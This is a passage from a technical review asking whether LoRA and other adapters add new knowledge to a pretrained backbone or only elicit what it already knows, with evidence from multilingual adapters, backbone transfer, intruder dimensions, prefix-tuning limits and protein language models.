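This experiment used two backbones, XLM-R and mBERT, each pretrained on about 100 languages. The table gives accuracy at judging how two sentences relate, after training on English examples. The second and fourth columns are averages over ten other languages.

| Language adapter during testing | XLM-R, English | XLM-R, others | mBERT, English | mBERT, others |
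|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, as in training | 81.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 | 63.0 |
| The test language's own | – | 70.6 | – | 59.0 |
| None, after training with English | 81.5 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 53.6 |
| None in training or testing | 81.7 | 70.7 | 77.7 | 62.2 |

None of these changes affected XLM-R much, so the backbone and task adapter must have supplied nearly all of its competence. Removing the English adapter from mBERT lowered its scores by 9.4 points in other languages and 7.2 in English. But an mBERT model that never had a language adapter did almost as well as the complete system, so most of the drop came from the task adapter's reliance on the removed adapter, not from lost knowledge of English. A loss after removal can count as evidence of stored knowledge only when there is a control in which the remaining parts were trained without the removed one.

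Some language adapters did contribute. On the same task, XLM-R scored 65.2% in Swahili with the Swahili adapter, 59.0% with the English one and 62.7% when it had never had a language adapter. Swahili made up a very small part of XLM-R's pretraining data, so an adapter had more to add. But exchanging adapters can also greatly reduce accuracy. The Arabic adapter reduced mBERT's accuracy in Arabic from 62.7% to 38.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Kunz and Holmström conclude that the effect of these adapters is highly inconsistent across tasks, languages and models.

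A language that the backbone had never seen would be the most informative. Quechua was missing from the pretraining data of both XLM-R and mBERT, but the only Quechua test was to choose the more likely cause or result of an event from two options. With a Quechua adapter, XLM-R scored 51.4% and mBERT 52.6%, which is too close to the 50% expected from guessing to show what the adapters held.

### Which facts a knowledge adapter absorbs

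Some developers train adapters to add facts. K-Adapter, for example, adds three layers to a frozen RoBERTa and trains them on sentences matched to entries in the database Wikidata, such as Adam Smith's place of birth. The adapted model does better at classifying people, places and other things mentioned in a text. In *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) asked how much of the Wikidata material the adapter had absorbed.

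Hou and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of each person or thing before and after adaptation, and trained a probe to reproduce the change. The probe could use information from anything the database connects to that item. If the representation of Adam Smith had changed in a way that drew on Kirkcaldy, his birthplace, the probe gave that connection a high weight. They counted a fact as absorbed if its connection had a weight above 0.1.

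By this measure, only 10.09% of the training sentences concerned absorbed facts. The share was 10.95% for places of birth and less than 0.01% for dates of birth and death. The number of sentences about a fact made no difference (correlation −0.0055). Hou and colleagues then retrained K-Adapter on only that tenth of the sentences. Its scores on two tests of classifying people and things barely changed, from 75.94 to 75.95 and from 76.69 to 76.59.

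The 10% figure depends heavily on the probe. The weights for all of an item's connections, including its connection to itself, add up to 1, so at most nine can be above 0.1. If a country has thousands of entries, the probe will therefore count almost none of them as absorbed. This may help explain why only 0.12% of the facts about which country something belongs to passed the test. The second training run is better evidence that most of the sentences were unnecessary, but only for these tests, because recognising that Adam Smith was a person doesn't require knowing his date of birth.

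K-Adapter's training may explain why it stored so little. The adapter received a sentence that stated a fact and had to identify the relation, such as a place of birth. It could do this by reading the sentence, without recalling the fact. Tan and colleagues' questions about personnel records worked the same way, except for those about the planted codes, which supervised training did store. An adapter trained on a collection of facts may therefore learn to recognise how people write about them, and its developers should test recall before saying it stores knowledge.

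### Moving an adapter to another backbone

Attaching a trained adapter to a different backbone is often impossible because the matrices do not match. *Heirloom* (2026) describes this problem for phones that keep a personal LoRA for each user. After an upgrade, the new backbone may have fewer layers, different matrices in each layer and a different numbering of tokens.

Even when every matrix has the same shape, an adapter may do nothing on another backbone. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, studied seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All seven have the same architecture but different pretraining. The accuracy results, averaged over eight image tasks, first appeared in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026):

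| Adapters attached to each backbone | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.85% |
| Its own | 90.34% |
| The sum of the other six backbones' adapters | 59.91% |
| The sum of all seven | 90.06% |

Six adapters trained for the right task on other backbones gave almost no benefit. They also did little harm, so a single summed update could serve all seven models.

Kawamoto and colleagues explain this by the way attention works. To decide which earlier information to use, a model multiplies a query vector q by a key vector k. If one rotates both by the same matrix R, the result does not change:

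(Rq)ᵀ(Rk) = qᵀk

The same network can therefore exist in many internal coordinate systems, and nothing makes separate pretraining runs arrive at the same one. An adapter learns in the coordinates of its own backbone, so in another backbone its update points in an effectively random direction. In a space with millions of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. Kawamoto and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming the coordinates are random and independent. They also measured the similarity of updates on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two adapters trained separately on the same backbone and task averaged 0.424, while adapters for the same task on different backbones averaged 0.0002.

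If an adapter fails when moved to a new backbone, this therefore does not show that it only elicited the original backbone's knowledge. An adapter that stored 1,000 phone numbers would presumably fail too, because the new backbone could not decode numbers encoded in the original backbone's internal representations.

Transfers between related backbones work better. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained a LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B and attached it to copies of the model further pretrained on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news. The LoRA did worse on these copies than on the original backbone, but still better than no adapter. Further pretraining starts from the old weights, so it probably leaves most of the coordinates unchanged.

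After a different update to the backbone, attaching the old adapter gave 35.6% accuracy on sorting newsgroup posts by topic. Xu and colleagues then searched for better scaling factors, and multiplying the adapter by 1.9 and the backbone's update by 0.6 raised accuracy to 77.2%. Two numbers can't contain much information about newsgroups, so the old adapter and the backbone must already have contained most of what the task needed. The low accuracy came largely from a mismatch of scale, as did the poor result with Tan and colleagues' random backbone.

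Other methods try to convert the adapter to work with a different backbone. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter during training to directions that its backbone already uses, then projects it onto the corresponding directions of a related model. An image style learned on one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion transferred this way without further training, but an ordinary LoRA did not transfer it. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of unrelated language models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and reports successful transfers without training data. *GRAFT* (2026) uses the transferred LoRA only as a starting point for further training.

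A successful translation shows that at least some of what training added can work outside the original backbone. It does not show how much domain knowledge the adapter held, because the new backbone may have the same latent competence and need only a small change to use it. A mathematics adapter could work on both Qwen and Llama for this reason.

*Heirloom* has the new backbone learn from the old personal model's answers instead of translating weights. This can transfer a user's preferences, which neither backbone could have learned in pretraining, even though it reuses no adapter weights. To test whether translated weights can also carry such information, one could train an adapter on invented phone numbers, translate it and check whether the new backbone outputs them.

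## What the low-rank update does inside the network

Swapping adapters can show whether a competence depends on the adapter, but reveals little about what the adapter does. Researchers can learn more by comparing the trained update BA with the matrix W it modifies. An update that mainly strengthens connections already in W looks like elicitation, while one that adds connections W lacks might hold new knowledge.

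### Comparing the update with the backbone's weights

The comparison relies on the singular value decomposition, which TinyLoRA also uses. It splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix connects the two directions. A large W has thousands of these pairs, while a rank-4 update has four.

Hu and colleagues measured how strongly W already makes the connections in an update. With the update's output directions as the columns of U and its input directions as the columns of V, they calculated

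UᵀWV

For a rank-4 update, this gives 16 numbers, each measuring how strongly W connects one input direction to one output direction. Hu and colleagues summarised them by their Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. They repeated the calculation with W's own strongest directions and with random ones. The figures come from one attention matrix W in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers, whose full norm is 61.95.

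| Directions used for U and V | Norm at rank 4 | Norm at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The update's | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| W's strongest | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.33 |

At rank 4, the pretrained weight matrix W was 16 times as strong in the update's directions as in random ones, but far weaker than in its own top directions. The update had a norm of 6.91, about 21.5 times W's norm of 0.32 in the update's directions. Hu and colleagues call this ratio the amplification factor, and conclude that LoRA may amplify features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise, which would be elicitation.

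At rank 64 the amplification factor was only about 2. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the task needed few directions and that most of the extra ones were not amplified much. In support, they found that adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 shared their strongest direction but few of the others. Those other directions may be mostly training noise.

The amplification factor is easy to misread because it is largest when W contains least of the update. A random update of the same size would have a factor of about 350 (6.91 divided by 0.02). The evidence for elicitation is therefore that W overlaps more with the learned update (0.32) than with a random one (0.02), but this could have another explanation. Each training step changes a matrix along the inputs it has just received, and the layers below shape those inputs in both pretraining and fine-tuning. An adapter that memorised phone numbers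 would probably also overlap with W more than a random matrix does. Hu and colleagues did not test such an adapter, and a correlation in one matrix cannot show that the amplified directions produced the better answers.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared W with the adapted matrix, W + BA. They took the ten strongest singular vectors of the adapted matrix and looked for similar ones in W, using the same 0-to-1 similarity scale as Kawamoto and colleagues. If a vector resembled none of W's, they called it an intruder dimension. LoRA training on code or mathematics produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning and a rank-2048 LoRA trained on mathematics produced almost none.

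Intruders don't necessarily contradict the idea that LoRA amplifies what W contains, because a vector can be a mixture of W's singular vectors without being similar to any one of them. An equal mixture of 100 singular vectors has a similarity of only 0.1 to each. An update could therefore strengthen a weak combination of existing connections, as Hu and colleagues suggest, and still produce an intruder. *VeFA* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using the whole subspaces that the singular vectors span to define intruders.

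To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training:

W_new = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)uσvᵀ

Here ΔW is the full update, scaling included, and uσvᵀ is the strongest intruder in the matrix. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting (the damage to the model's predictions on pretraining text) by 33.3% and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

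Most of the intruders' strength thus harmed the model's general abilities without helping its mathematics. The remaining 30% might still have mattered for the task, so the experiment does not prove that intruders hold nothing useful. But in a series of runs on RoBERTa, the number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97) and not significantly with test accuracy.

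Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain when intruders appear. From the singular values of W alone, they calculate a critical strength θ̄ for each matrix. They expect an intruder when the strongest connection in the update exceeds it:

(α/r)σ₁(BA) > θ̄

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. Across 18 adapters, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices was as accurate, but unlike this guess, the formula needs no measurements of the adapted model and can distinguish matrices that will have intruders from those that will not.

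It also explains the difference from full fine-tuning, which spread its update over roughly 350 to 385 directions in the tested models. Even the strongest of these directions was typically more than 100 times too weak to produce an intruder dimension.

Rank-256 mathematics adapters trained with the same recipe produced intruder dimensions in none of OLMo-2's matrices and 91% of Mistral's. Halving Mistral's learning rate reduced its share to 27%, while its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. The number of intruders therefore depends heavily on the backbone and the strength of training, and is a poor measure of how much an adapter has learned.

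### How many directions an adapter needs

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, removed parts of trained adapters to see which ones were necessary. They adapted only the last four layers of two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2. The columns of B determine the directions in which an adapter can change a layer's output. Sato and colleagues kept only the part of B within a chosen set of directions, or only the part outside it, without further training. The table gives the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems solved.

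| Part of the update kept | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 48.4 |
| All | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Within directions found earlier in the adapter's training | 53.1 | 60.9 |
| Outside those directions | 29.3 | 47.1 |
| Within the backbone's main activation directions | 31.1 | 50.8 |
| Outside those directions | 61.1 | 63.9 |

The result of the first comparison was almost guaranteed, because the directions from earlier training contained over 95% of the update's squared size. The last two rows are more informative. The backbone's main activation directions, along which its internal states vary most on the task, contained less than 1% of the update, and removing that part did no harm. As in GPT-3, the adapter worked mostly outside the directions that the backbone emphasised.

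Sato and colleagues also kept only the strongest two, four or eight directions in each adapted matrix and resumed training. Two or four were enough for the best result in all 12 runs, but the differences were small and each test had only about 250 questions. The effect is much more concentrated in the Qwen adapter than in the Llama adapter. Removing a single direction from the Qwen adapter lowered its mathematics accuracy by 14.3 points, while the most damaging removal from the Llama adapter lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

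An update that uses few directions can still hold a lot of information, because each direction consists of thousands of numbers. In the memorisation experiments by Tan and colleagues, a rank-1 adapter stored nearly all of 563,000 random bits. Sparse updates are compatible with elicitation but do not rule out storage.

### Adapters that add a constant vector

Applied to an input x, the r terms of a LoRA update are:

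BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + … + b_r(a_r·x)

Here each a is a row of A, and each b is the matching column of B. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares the LoRA update to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. With LoRA, the amount of each b added, a·x, can vary with the input x. If these amounts hardly vary, the adapter does little more than add one constant vector.

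In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found adapters that behave this way. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from training examples that never state it. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then had to name the city and answer questions about it. In another, it learned to choose risky or safe options, then had to describe its own attitude to risk.

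Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA on one matrix in one layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors pointed in almost the same direction, apart from differences in sign. A constant vector extracted from the adapter reproduced part of its effect, and a vector trained from scratch generalised as well as the LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tasks. The tokens favoured by an extracted "safe" vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

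They hypothesize that the backbone already represents the relevant concept and that training finds a vector that activates it. The city task shows how a module can both hold knowledge and elicit the backbone's. The backbone cannot already contain the fact that City 12345 is Tokyo, so training must supply it. But picking one city out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, and the backbone can supply everything else about Tokyo.

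The evidence for this hypothesis is incomplete. In a task about hidden mathematical functions, separate training runs found quite different vectors, although one might expect similar ones if training simply found the backbone's existing concept. The learned vectors also differed from the one obtained by subtracting the codename's activations from those of the real function. Adapters on every layer almost completely failed to generalise on the city and function tasks, perhaps because they overfitted. The simple account applies to the adapters that generalised, and others may store their training answers in a more complicated way.

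Constant vectors can also improve a model's performance at mathematics. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained them with RL and nearly matched full RL training in most settings, while LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. The paper treats this as evidence that the models already had the ability to solve the problems. That conclusion relies on its working assumption that a vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones.

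### Why a prefix is more limited than LoRA

Prefix-tuning freezes the backbone and trains a few vectors that go before the input at every layer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that within one attention layer, a prefix cannot change how the model divides its attention among the input tokens. Suppose token i gives token j a score of z_ij. Its share of attention is

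A_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_k exp(z_ik)

A one-vector prefix p adds a term to the denominator but leaves every numerator alone. If the prefix receives a share a_i of the attention, all other shares shrink by the same factor:

A′_ij = (1 − a_i)A_ij

For example, if a token divides its attention 60% to 40% between two others and the prefix takes half, the shares become 30% and 20%. Their ratio is still 3 to 2. The layer's output, originally t_i, becomes

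t′_i = a_i W_V p + (1 − a_i)t_i

where W_V is the matrix that turns attended vectors into output. The input affects only how much of the fixed vector W_V p the prefix adds, so a one-vector prefix resembles the steering vectors described above.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%, because the new task required attention to the largest digits first. Another model had learned four tasks without being told which one to perform, and with the right prefix it performed any of them with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix, a deeper model combined two skills it had already learned, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached only 1% on a task that required counting repeated digits, which that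 model had never learned.

LoRA can escape this limit by changing the matrices that produce the attention scores. Suppose a rank-1 update baᵀ modifies the query matrix. Ignoring a constant scale, the new score is

z′_ij = z_ij + (a·x_i)(b·k_j)

where x_i is the input at token i and k_j is the key vector of token j. The added term can differ from one token to the next. Raising the second token's score by 1 in the earlier example would change the division from 60–40 to about 36–64. LoRA can therefore learn new attention patterns, although a trained adapter may not use this freedom. The adapters that act like constant vectors apparently do not need it.

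The limit on prefixes is also weaker in a deep network, because a prefix that changes one layer's output can alter attention in the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) finds that even prefixes that perform badly can substantially change attention patterns in real language models, and concludes that some other weakness must explain the poor results. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a proof that suitable prefixes can make a transformer approximate any continuous function, but the proof does not show that training can find them. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) points out that such proofs also rely on particular backbone weights that pretraining may never produce. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also see practical limits to prompting.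 They treat it as giving evidence to a model that has learned a range of tasks, and argue that some new tasks require changes to the weights.

### Adapting an English model to other languages

Adapting a model to a language absent from pretraining is a harder test of whether adapters rely on what the backbone knows. In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) trained a 24-layer model on English and then adapted it separately to German, French, Hebrew and Arabic. They used small bottleneck adapters and repeated some experiments with LoRA. To track how a prediction developed, they converted the model's internal state after each layer into the ten most probable next tokens.

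Few of these tokens belonged to the new language between the second layer and the last two. Its share then rose sharply, and LoRA showed the same pattern. Disabling the adapter in a single layer usually did little harm, but in the last two layers it raised perplexity (roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between) by more than 100.

Alabi and colleagues tested whether the adapters worked in a part of the model's internal space that English did not use. They identified the dimensions that best distinguished adapted from unadapted states and set the adapter's output there to zero. This badly damaged predictions, but zeroing random dimensions did too, so the adaptation was not confined to an isolated region. They also found the two main directions that organised English words by part of speech, and the German and French states had a similar arrangement in nearly every layer. The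 adapters seem to have reused the grammatical structure that the backbone had learned from English.

The backbone could not have supplied the Arabic words, however. Much of the new vocabulary could be in the input and output embeddings, which Alabi and colleagues also retrained, rather than in the adapters. Each set of embeddings has 1,024 weights for each of 250,000 tokens, so together they account for about 512 million of the model's 814 million weights, compared with only about 3 million in the adapters. The adapters could connect the new vocabulary to the English model's existing structure.

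This pattern also depends on the backbone. In the multilingual mBERT, tokens from newly added languages made up as much as 60% of the top predictions by the middle layers. Converting internal states into tokens is approximate, so the middle layers may contain information about Arabic even if the share of Arabic tokens is low.

### From the place of a change to the source of the information

Inspecting weights and activations can show which layers and directions an adapter changes, and removing or replacing those directions can show whether the model depends on them. But a model may depend on a direction that contains very little of the skill. The single direction whose removal lowered Qwen's score by 14.3 points was in a query matrix, so removing it could have misdirected attention and disabled arithmetic that the backbone performs elsewhere.

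To find where the information is stored, researchers need adapters whose contents they already know. They could train one adapter on random identifiers and another on addition that the backbone can mostly do, then remove directions from both and round the remaining numbers more and more coarsely. The first adapter should start to lose identifiers once it has too few bits to store them, while the second should still add after much heavier compression. Researchers could then run the same test on a medical or legal adapter whose contents are unknown, scoring facts new to the backbone separately from skills it may already have.

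## Protein models: backbones that know proteins and backbones that do not

Protein research allows a comparison of backbones with very different pretraining, because some groups adapt networks trained on millions of protein sequences and others adapt language models trained mainly on ordinary text. If adapters mostly elicit knowledge already in the backbone, a small adapter should be enough for a protein network, while a text model should need far more training. Hu and colleagues made a similar prediction about languages missing from pretraining.

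### What protein language models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids, and a protein language model learns from these strings as a text model learns from words. The ESM-2 models, which range from 8 million to 15 billion weights, learn to predict hidden letters in a sequence from the visible ones. ProtT5 learns in a similar way and has 1.2 billion weights in the part that processes input sequences.

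Predicting masked amino acids teaches a model which ones tend to occur together. Two that are far apart in the chain may touch once the protein folds, so a change in one often goes with a change in the other. ESM-2's attention scores reflect this well enough for a simple linear formula to predict which pairs touch. But the sequences come without laboratory measurements, so pretraining includes no data on how soluble a protein is or how brightly it glows.

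Researchers supply that information by training on measured examples. Typical tasks are predicting a protein's solubility, its location in the cell, whether it binds to another protein, and how mutations affect it. With *frozen embeddings*, researchers run each protein through the unchanged model and train only a small prediction network, or head, on the last layer's outputs (the embeddings). With LoRA or full fine-tuning, they adapt the backbone and train the head.

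### The gap between frozen embeddings and LoRA

The adapter adds the difference between the frozen and LoRA scores. *SEQPROFT* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) measured this difference on 11 datasets by training rank-32 adapters on the attention layers of three ESM-2 models. The table shows seven of the datasets and two of the models. The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers. The solubility row gives R², the share of variation the predictions explain. The other rows give rank correlations, which reach 1 when the predictions rank all the proteins correctly.

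| Task | 35M weights, frozen | 35M, LoRA | 650M weights, frozen | 650M, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | 74.5 | 75.2 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| Location in the cell | 75.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Type of fold | 57.7 | 61.9 | 64.6 | 68.2 |
| Solubility | 0.488 | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.546 |
| Heat stability | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.690 | 0.708 |
| Brightness of GFP variants | 0.621 | 0.684 | 0.633 | 0.684 |
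| Fitness of GB1 variants | 0.811 | 0.942 | 0.888 | 0.958 |

Accuracy in predicting secondary structure, the local pattern of helices and strands, depends almost entirely on the backbone model. The larger frozen model scored 7.3 points higher than the smaller one, and LoRA added only 0.7 points to either.

The results are very different in the last two rows, which each cover thousands of mutated versions of a single protein. The proteins are GFP, which glows green, and GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. With LoRA, both models ranked the GFP variants equally well, although one backbone is nearly 19 times as large as the other. On GB1, the small model with LoRA easily beat the large frozen one. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the smaller gaps may be noise. With LoRA, a mid-sized ESM-2 got slightly worse at predicting solubility.

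Schmirler, Heinzinger and Rost (2024), in *Fine-tuning protein language models boosts predictions across diverse tasks*, found a similar pattern with ESM-2, ProtT5 and another family, Ankh. They used LoRA on the larger models and full fine-tuning on the smaller ones. Adaptation beat frozen embeddings in 59 of 64 combinations of model and task, though not always by a significant margin. It helped substantially with mutated versions of single proteins, but improved ProtT5's secondary-structure predictions by at most 1.2 points. Schmirler and colleagues suggest that pretraining may already have captured secondary structure, or that accuracy may be near its limit. For disorder, the degree to which a stretch of protein lacks a fixed shape, training 2.5 million LoRA weights raised ProtT5's rank correlation from 0.72 to 0.736.

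Part of the gap may come from elicitation rather than from knowledge the adapter holds. The backbone's last layer loses some of the information in earlier layers, and fine-tuning can bring some of it forward. Researchers also often average a protein's embeddings over its whole length, which can hide the effect of one mutation in GFP, a protein of about 237 amino acids. LoRA could help just by strengthening the backbone's response to the mutation. But averaging cannot explain the whole gap, because Zhang and Liu's heads learn which positions to emphasise, and their GFP gap remained.

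The gap also depends on the head. *MI-PEFT* (Shen, 2026) trained six kinds of adapter on a 600-million-weight protein model to recognise proteins that remain stable in acid. Less than 1% of the weights were trained in each case, and all six adapters beat an earlier method that used a simple classifier on frozen embeddings. But *MI-PEFT* also replaced the simple classifier with a more elaborate head, which may have produced some of the gain.

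A small gap also does not prove that the backbone already contained the answer, because the head learns from the same measurements as the adapter. When the embeddings are frozen, only the head can store those measurements.

### Small updates on protein backbones

LoRA usually performs about as well as full fine-tuning on protein models. *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (Sledzieski, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2024) found this for predicting whether two proteins interact and for predicting the symmetry of complexes made of identical proteins. In *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on six tasks. They rounded the backbones to 4 bits per weight and trained rank-8 adapters. This generally gave scores within 5% of full fine-tuning and reduced peak memory use by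 63% on average.

Even rank 1 can be enough. Zhang and Liu found that, on the 35-million-weight ESM-2, rank 1 scored 0.944 on GB1, compared with 0.942 for rank 32. The two ranks were also nearly equal on four of the other five datasets they tried. Rank 1 did somewhat worse only at predicting which reactions an enzyme catalyses (0.779 against 0.798).

Even a rank-1 adapter has substantial capacity here. ESM-2's 12 layers each have four attention matrices of 480 by 480, so the adapter has about 46,000 weights. At the 2 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues measured in language models, it could store 92,000 bits. That is 13 bits for each of the 6,988 GB1 variants in the training set, enough to record every measurement quite precisely. Memorised measurements would not help with new variants, but an adapter of this size could also store a general rule that the backbone lacked.

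### Comparing representations before and after adaptation

Zeisler and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. They gave two versions of a model the same proteins and compared their internal states with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one model's state at one amino acid, and the same row of Y is the other model's state at that amino acid. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, and the formula assumes that every column has mean zero. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the amino acids in the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other. It falls towards 0 as the arrangements become unrelated.

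The early layers stayed close to the pretrained model under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The two methods diverged mostly in the middle and late layers, where LoRA changed the representations less. In the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions were nearly identical in every layer after training on solubility, but differed much more after training on GFP or GB1. This fits the larger gains that other studies found for those two proteins. But two adapted models can resemble each other either because neither has changed much or because both have changed in the same way.

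A separate test measured how well each layer groups proteins by the property of interest. It predicted each protein's value by averaging the measured values of its ten nearest neighbours in that layer. In most models, later layers did better than early ones, and this was already broadly true before fine-tuning. Zeisler and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies an existing organisation rather than creating it.

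This is some evidence of elicitation, but not of much knowledge about any particular property. Related proteins tend to have similar sequences and similar properties, so a model that grouped proteins only by sequence similarity could also do well on this test. Full fine-tuning improved the groupings more than LoRA did, though rounding the backbone to 4 bits may account for some of the difference.

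### When more pretraining does not help

If a backbone's knowledge of proteins produced these scores, more pretraining should generally improve them. Li, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, tested this in 370 experiments that varied the task, the type and size of model, the layer that supplied the features and the amount of pretraining. On nearly all tasks, pretrained models did better than a simple encoding of the sequence. On most tasks, though, performance did not keep improving with pretraining and relied on simple features that the models learn early. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (2026) summarises their ESM-2 result as performance levelling off in the middle layers on tasks that do not concern structure.

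Li and colleagues conclude that current pretraining does not match most uses of these models. Studies of model size also suggest this. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* (Vieira, Handojo and Wilke, 2025) found that larger models do not necessarily provide better frozen features than smaller ones. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models beyond a certain size get worse at predicting the effects of mutations. These predictions use the probability that a model gives to a sequence, and in larger models that probability can become a less reliable guide to how well the protein works.

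These results weaken the common argument that if a small adapter works, the backbone already had the domain knowledge. That inference is sound for school mathematics, where a network needs a great deal of knowledge just to process the questions, but it is much less reliable for a task that simple features can solve.

A small adapter is strong evidence about the backbone only if the task would be hard without the backbone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how many bits a backbone saves on a task. Suppose predicting some property takes 50,000 bits without a backbone and 30,000 bits with one. The 30,000-bit adaptation is under 4 kilobytes and would look like elicitation, but the backbone has supplied only 20,000 bits, less than half of the total.

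Shen's acid-stable proteins may be an example. They contain more acidic amino acids on average than the comparison proteins, and they make up most of the short sequences in the dataset. The two groups overlap too much in composition for amino acid counts alone to identify the acid-stable proteins, but a model could partly distinguish them using composition and length, neither of which requires pretraining. To measure how well it could do so, researchers could train the same adapter on a randomly initialized or barely pretrained version of the backbone.

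### Single proteins and poorly represented families

The datasets on variants of a single protein come closest to such a test. Schmirler and colleagues report that performance on them depended less on pretraining and mainly on the transformer architecture. After fine-tuning, small and large models did about equally well. Much of what the models learned about these variants must therefore have come from the measurements and be stored in the newly trained weights.

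This makes biological sense. A model learns from pretraining which sequences evolution has kept, but laboratory variants of GFP differ from one another by only a few amino acids, and most have probably never existed in nature. The sequences in a database therefore give little indication of which variants glow more brightly. The rules linking mutations to function may also be fairly simple, since a method that mostly adds up the effects of separate mutations fits part of the GB1 data without a neural network.

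Viral proteins are a partial gap in a backbone's knowledge, because protein models have seen some of them but relatively few. *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes* evaluated 12 versions of protein models, including ESM-2 and ProtT5, before and after training small sets of weights on viral sequences. The adapted models separated viral protein families more clearly and produced better alignments, which match up corresponding positions in related proteins. The best results came from a 3-billion-weight ESM-2 with contrastive training, which generally pulls related items together and pushes unrelated ones apart.

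The adapters may have stored facts about viral families that pretraining missed. But contrastive training rewards a model for separating groups, so it could also have strengthened weak distinctions that the backbone already made. Testing the adapted model on viral families left out of the adapter's training would help tell these explanations apart, because a large improvement on those families could not come from stored facts about them.

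### Text models that learn to read proteins

General language models have learned something about proteins from papers and textbooks, but have trained on few protein sequences. In *ProLLaMA*, Lv, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained LLaMA2, a text model with 7 billion weights, on about 48 million protein sequences before teaching it any tasks. They used a LoRA on every attention and MLP matrix, with a rank of 128 because protein sequences differ so much from ordinary language. They also trained the input embeddings and the output layer, since a letter can mean something different in a protein than in English.

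For the reported results, this stage trained 320 million weights in the LoRA and 262 million in the embeddings and output layer, or 582 million in total. The ESM-2 model used for comparison has 650 million. ProLLaMA's "adapter" is therefore almost as large as a complete protein model and has ample capacity to hold the protein knowledge such a model contains.

A further stage trained a rank-64 LoRA on over 11 million examples linking sequences to superfamilies, which are broad groups of related proteins. The model then gave the exact superfamily description for 62% of 10,000 test proteins, choosing from more than 11,000 superfamilies. It could also generate new proteins. A structure predictor's average confidence in them was 66.5 out of 100, compared with 68.3 for natural proteins and 61.1 for proteins from ProGen2, a model trained only on proteins. Proteins from a text model trained on protein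 instructions but not on a large sequence collection scored 37.1.

That last comparison suggests that LLaMA2 did not already contain the sequence patterns and had to learn them. The text backbone's contribution is less clear. It may have supplied a general ability to process long sequences, as well as the ability to process the English instructions. Training the same adapters on a randomly initialized backbone would show how much this contribution mattered.

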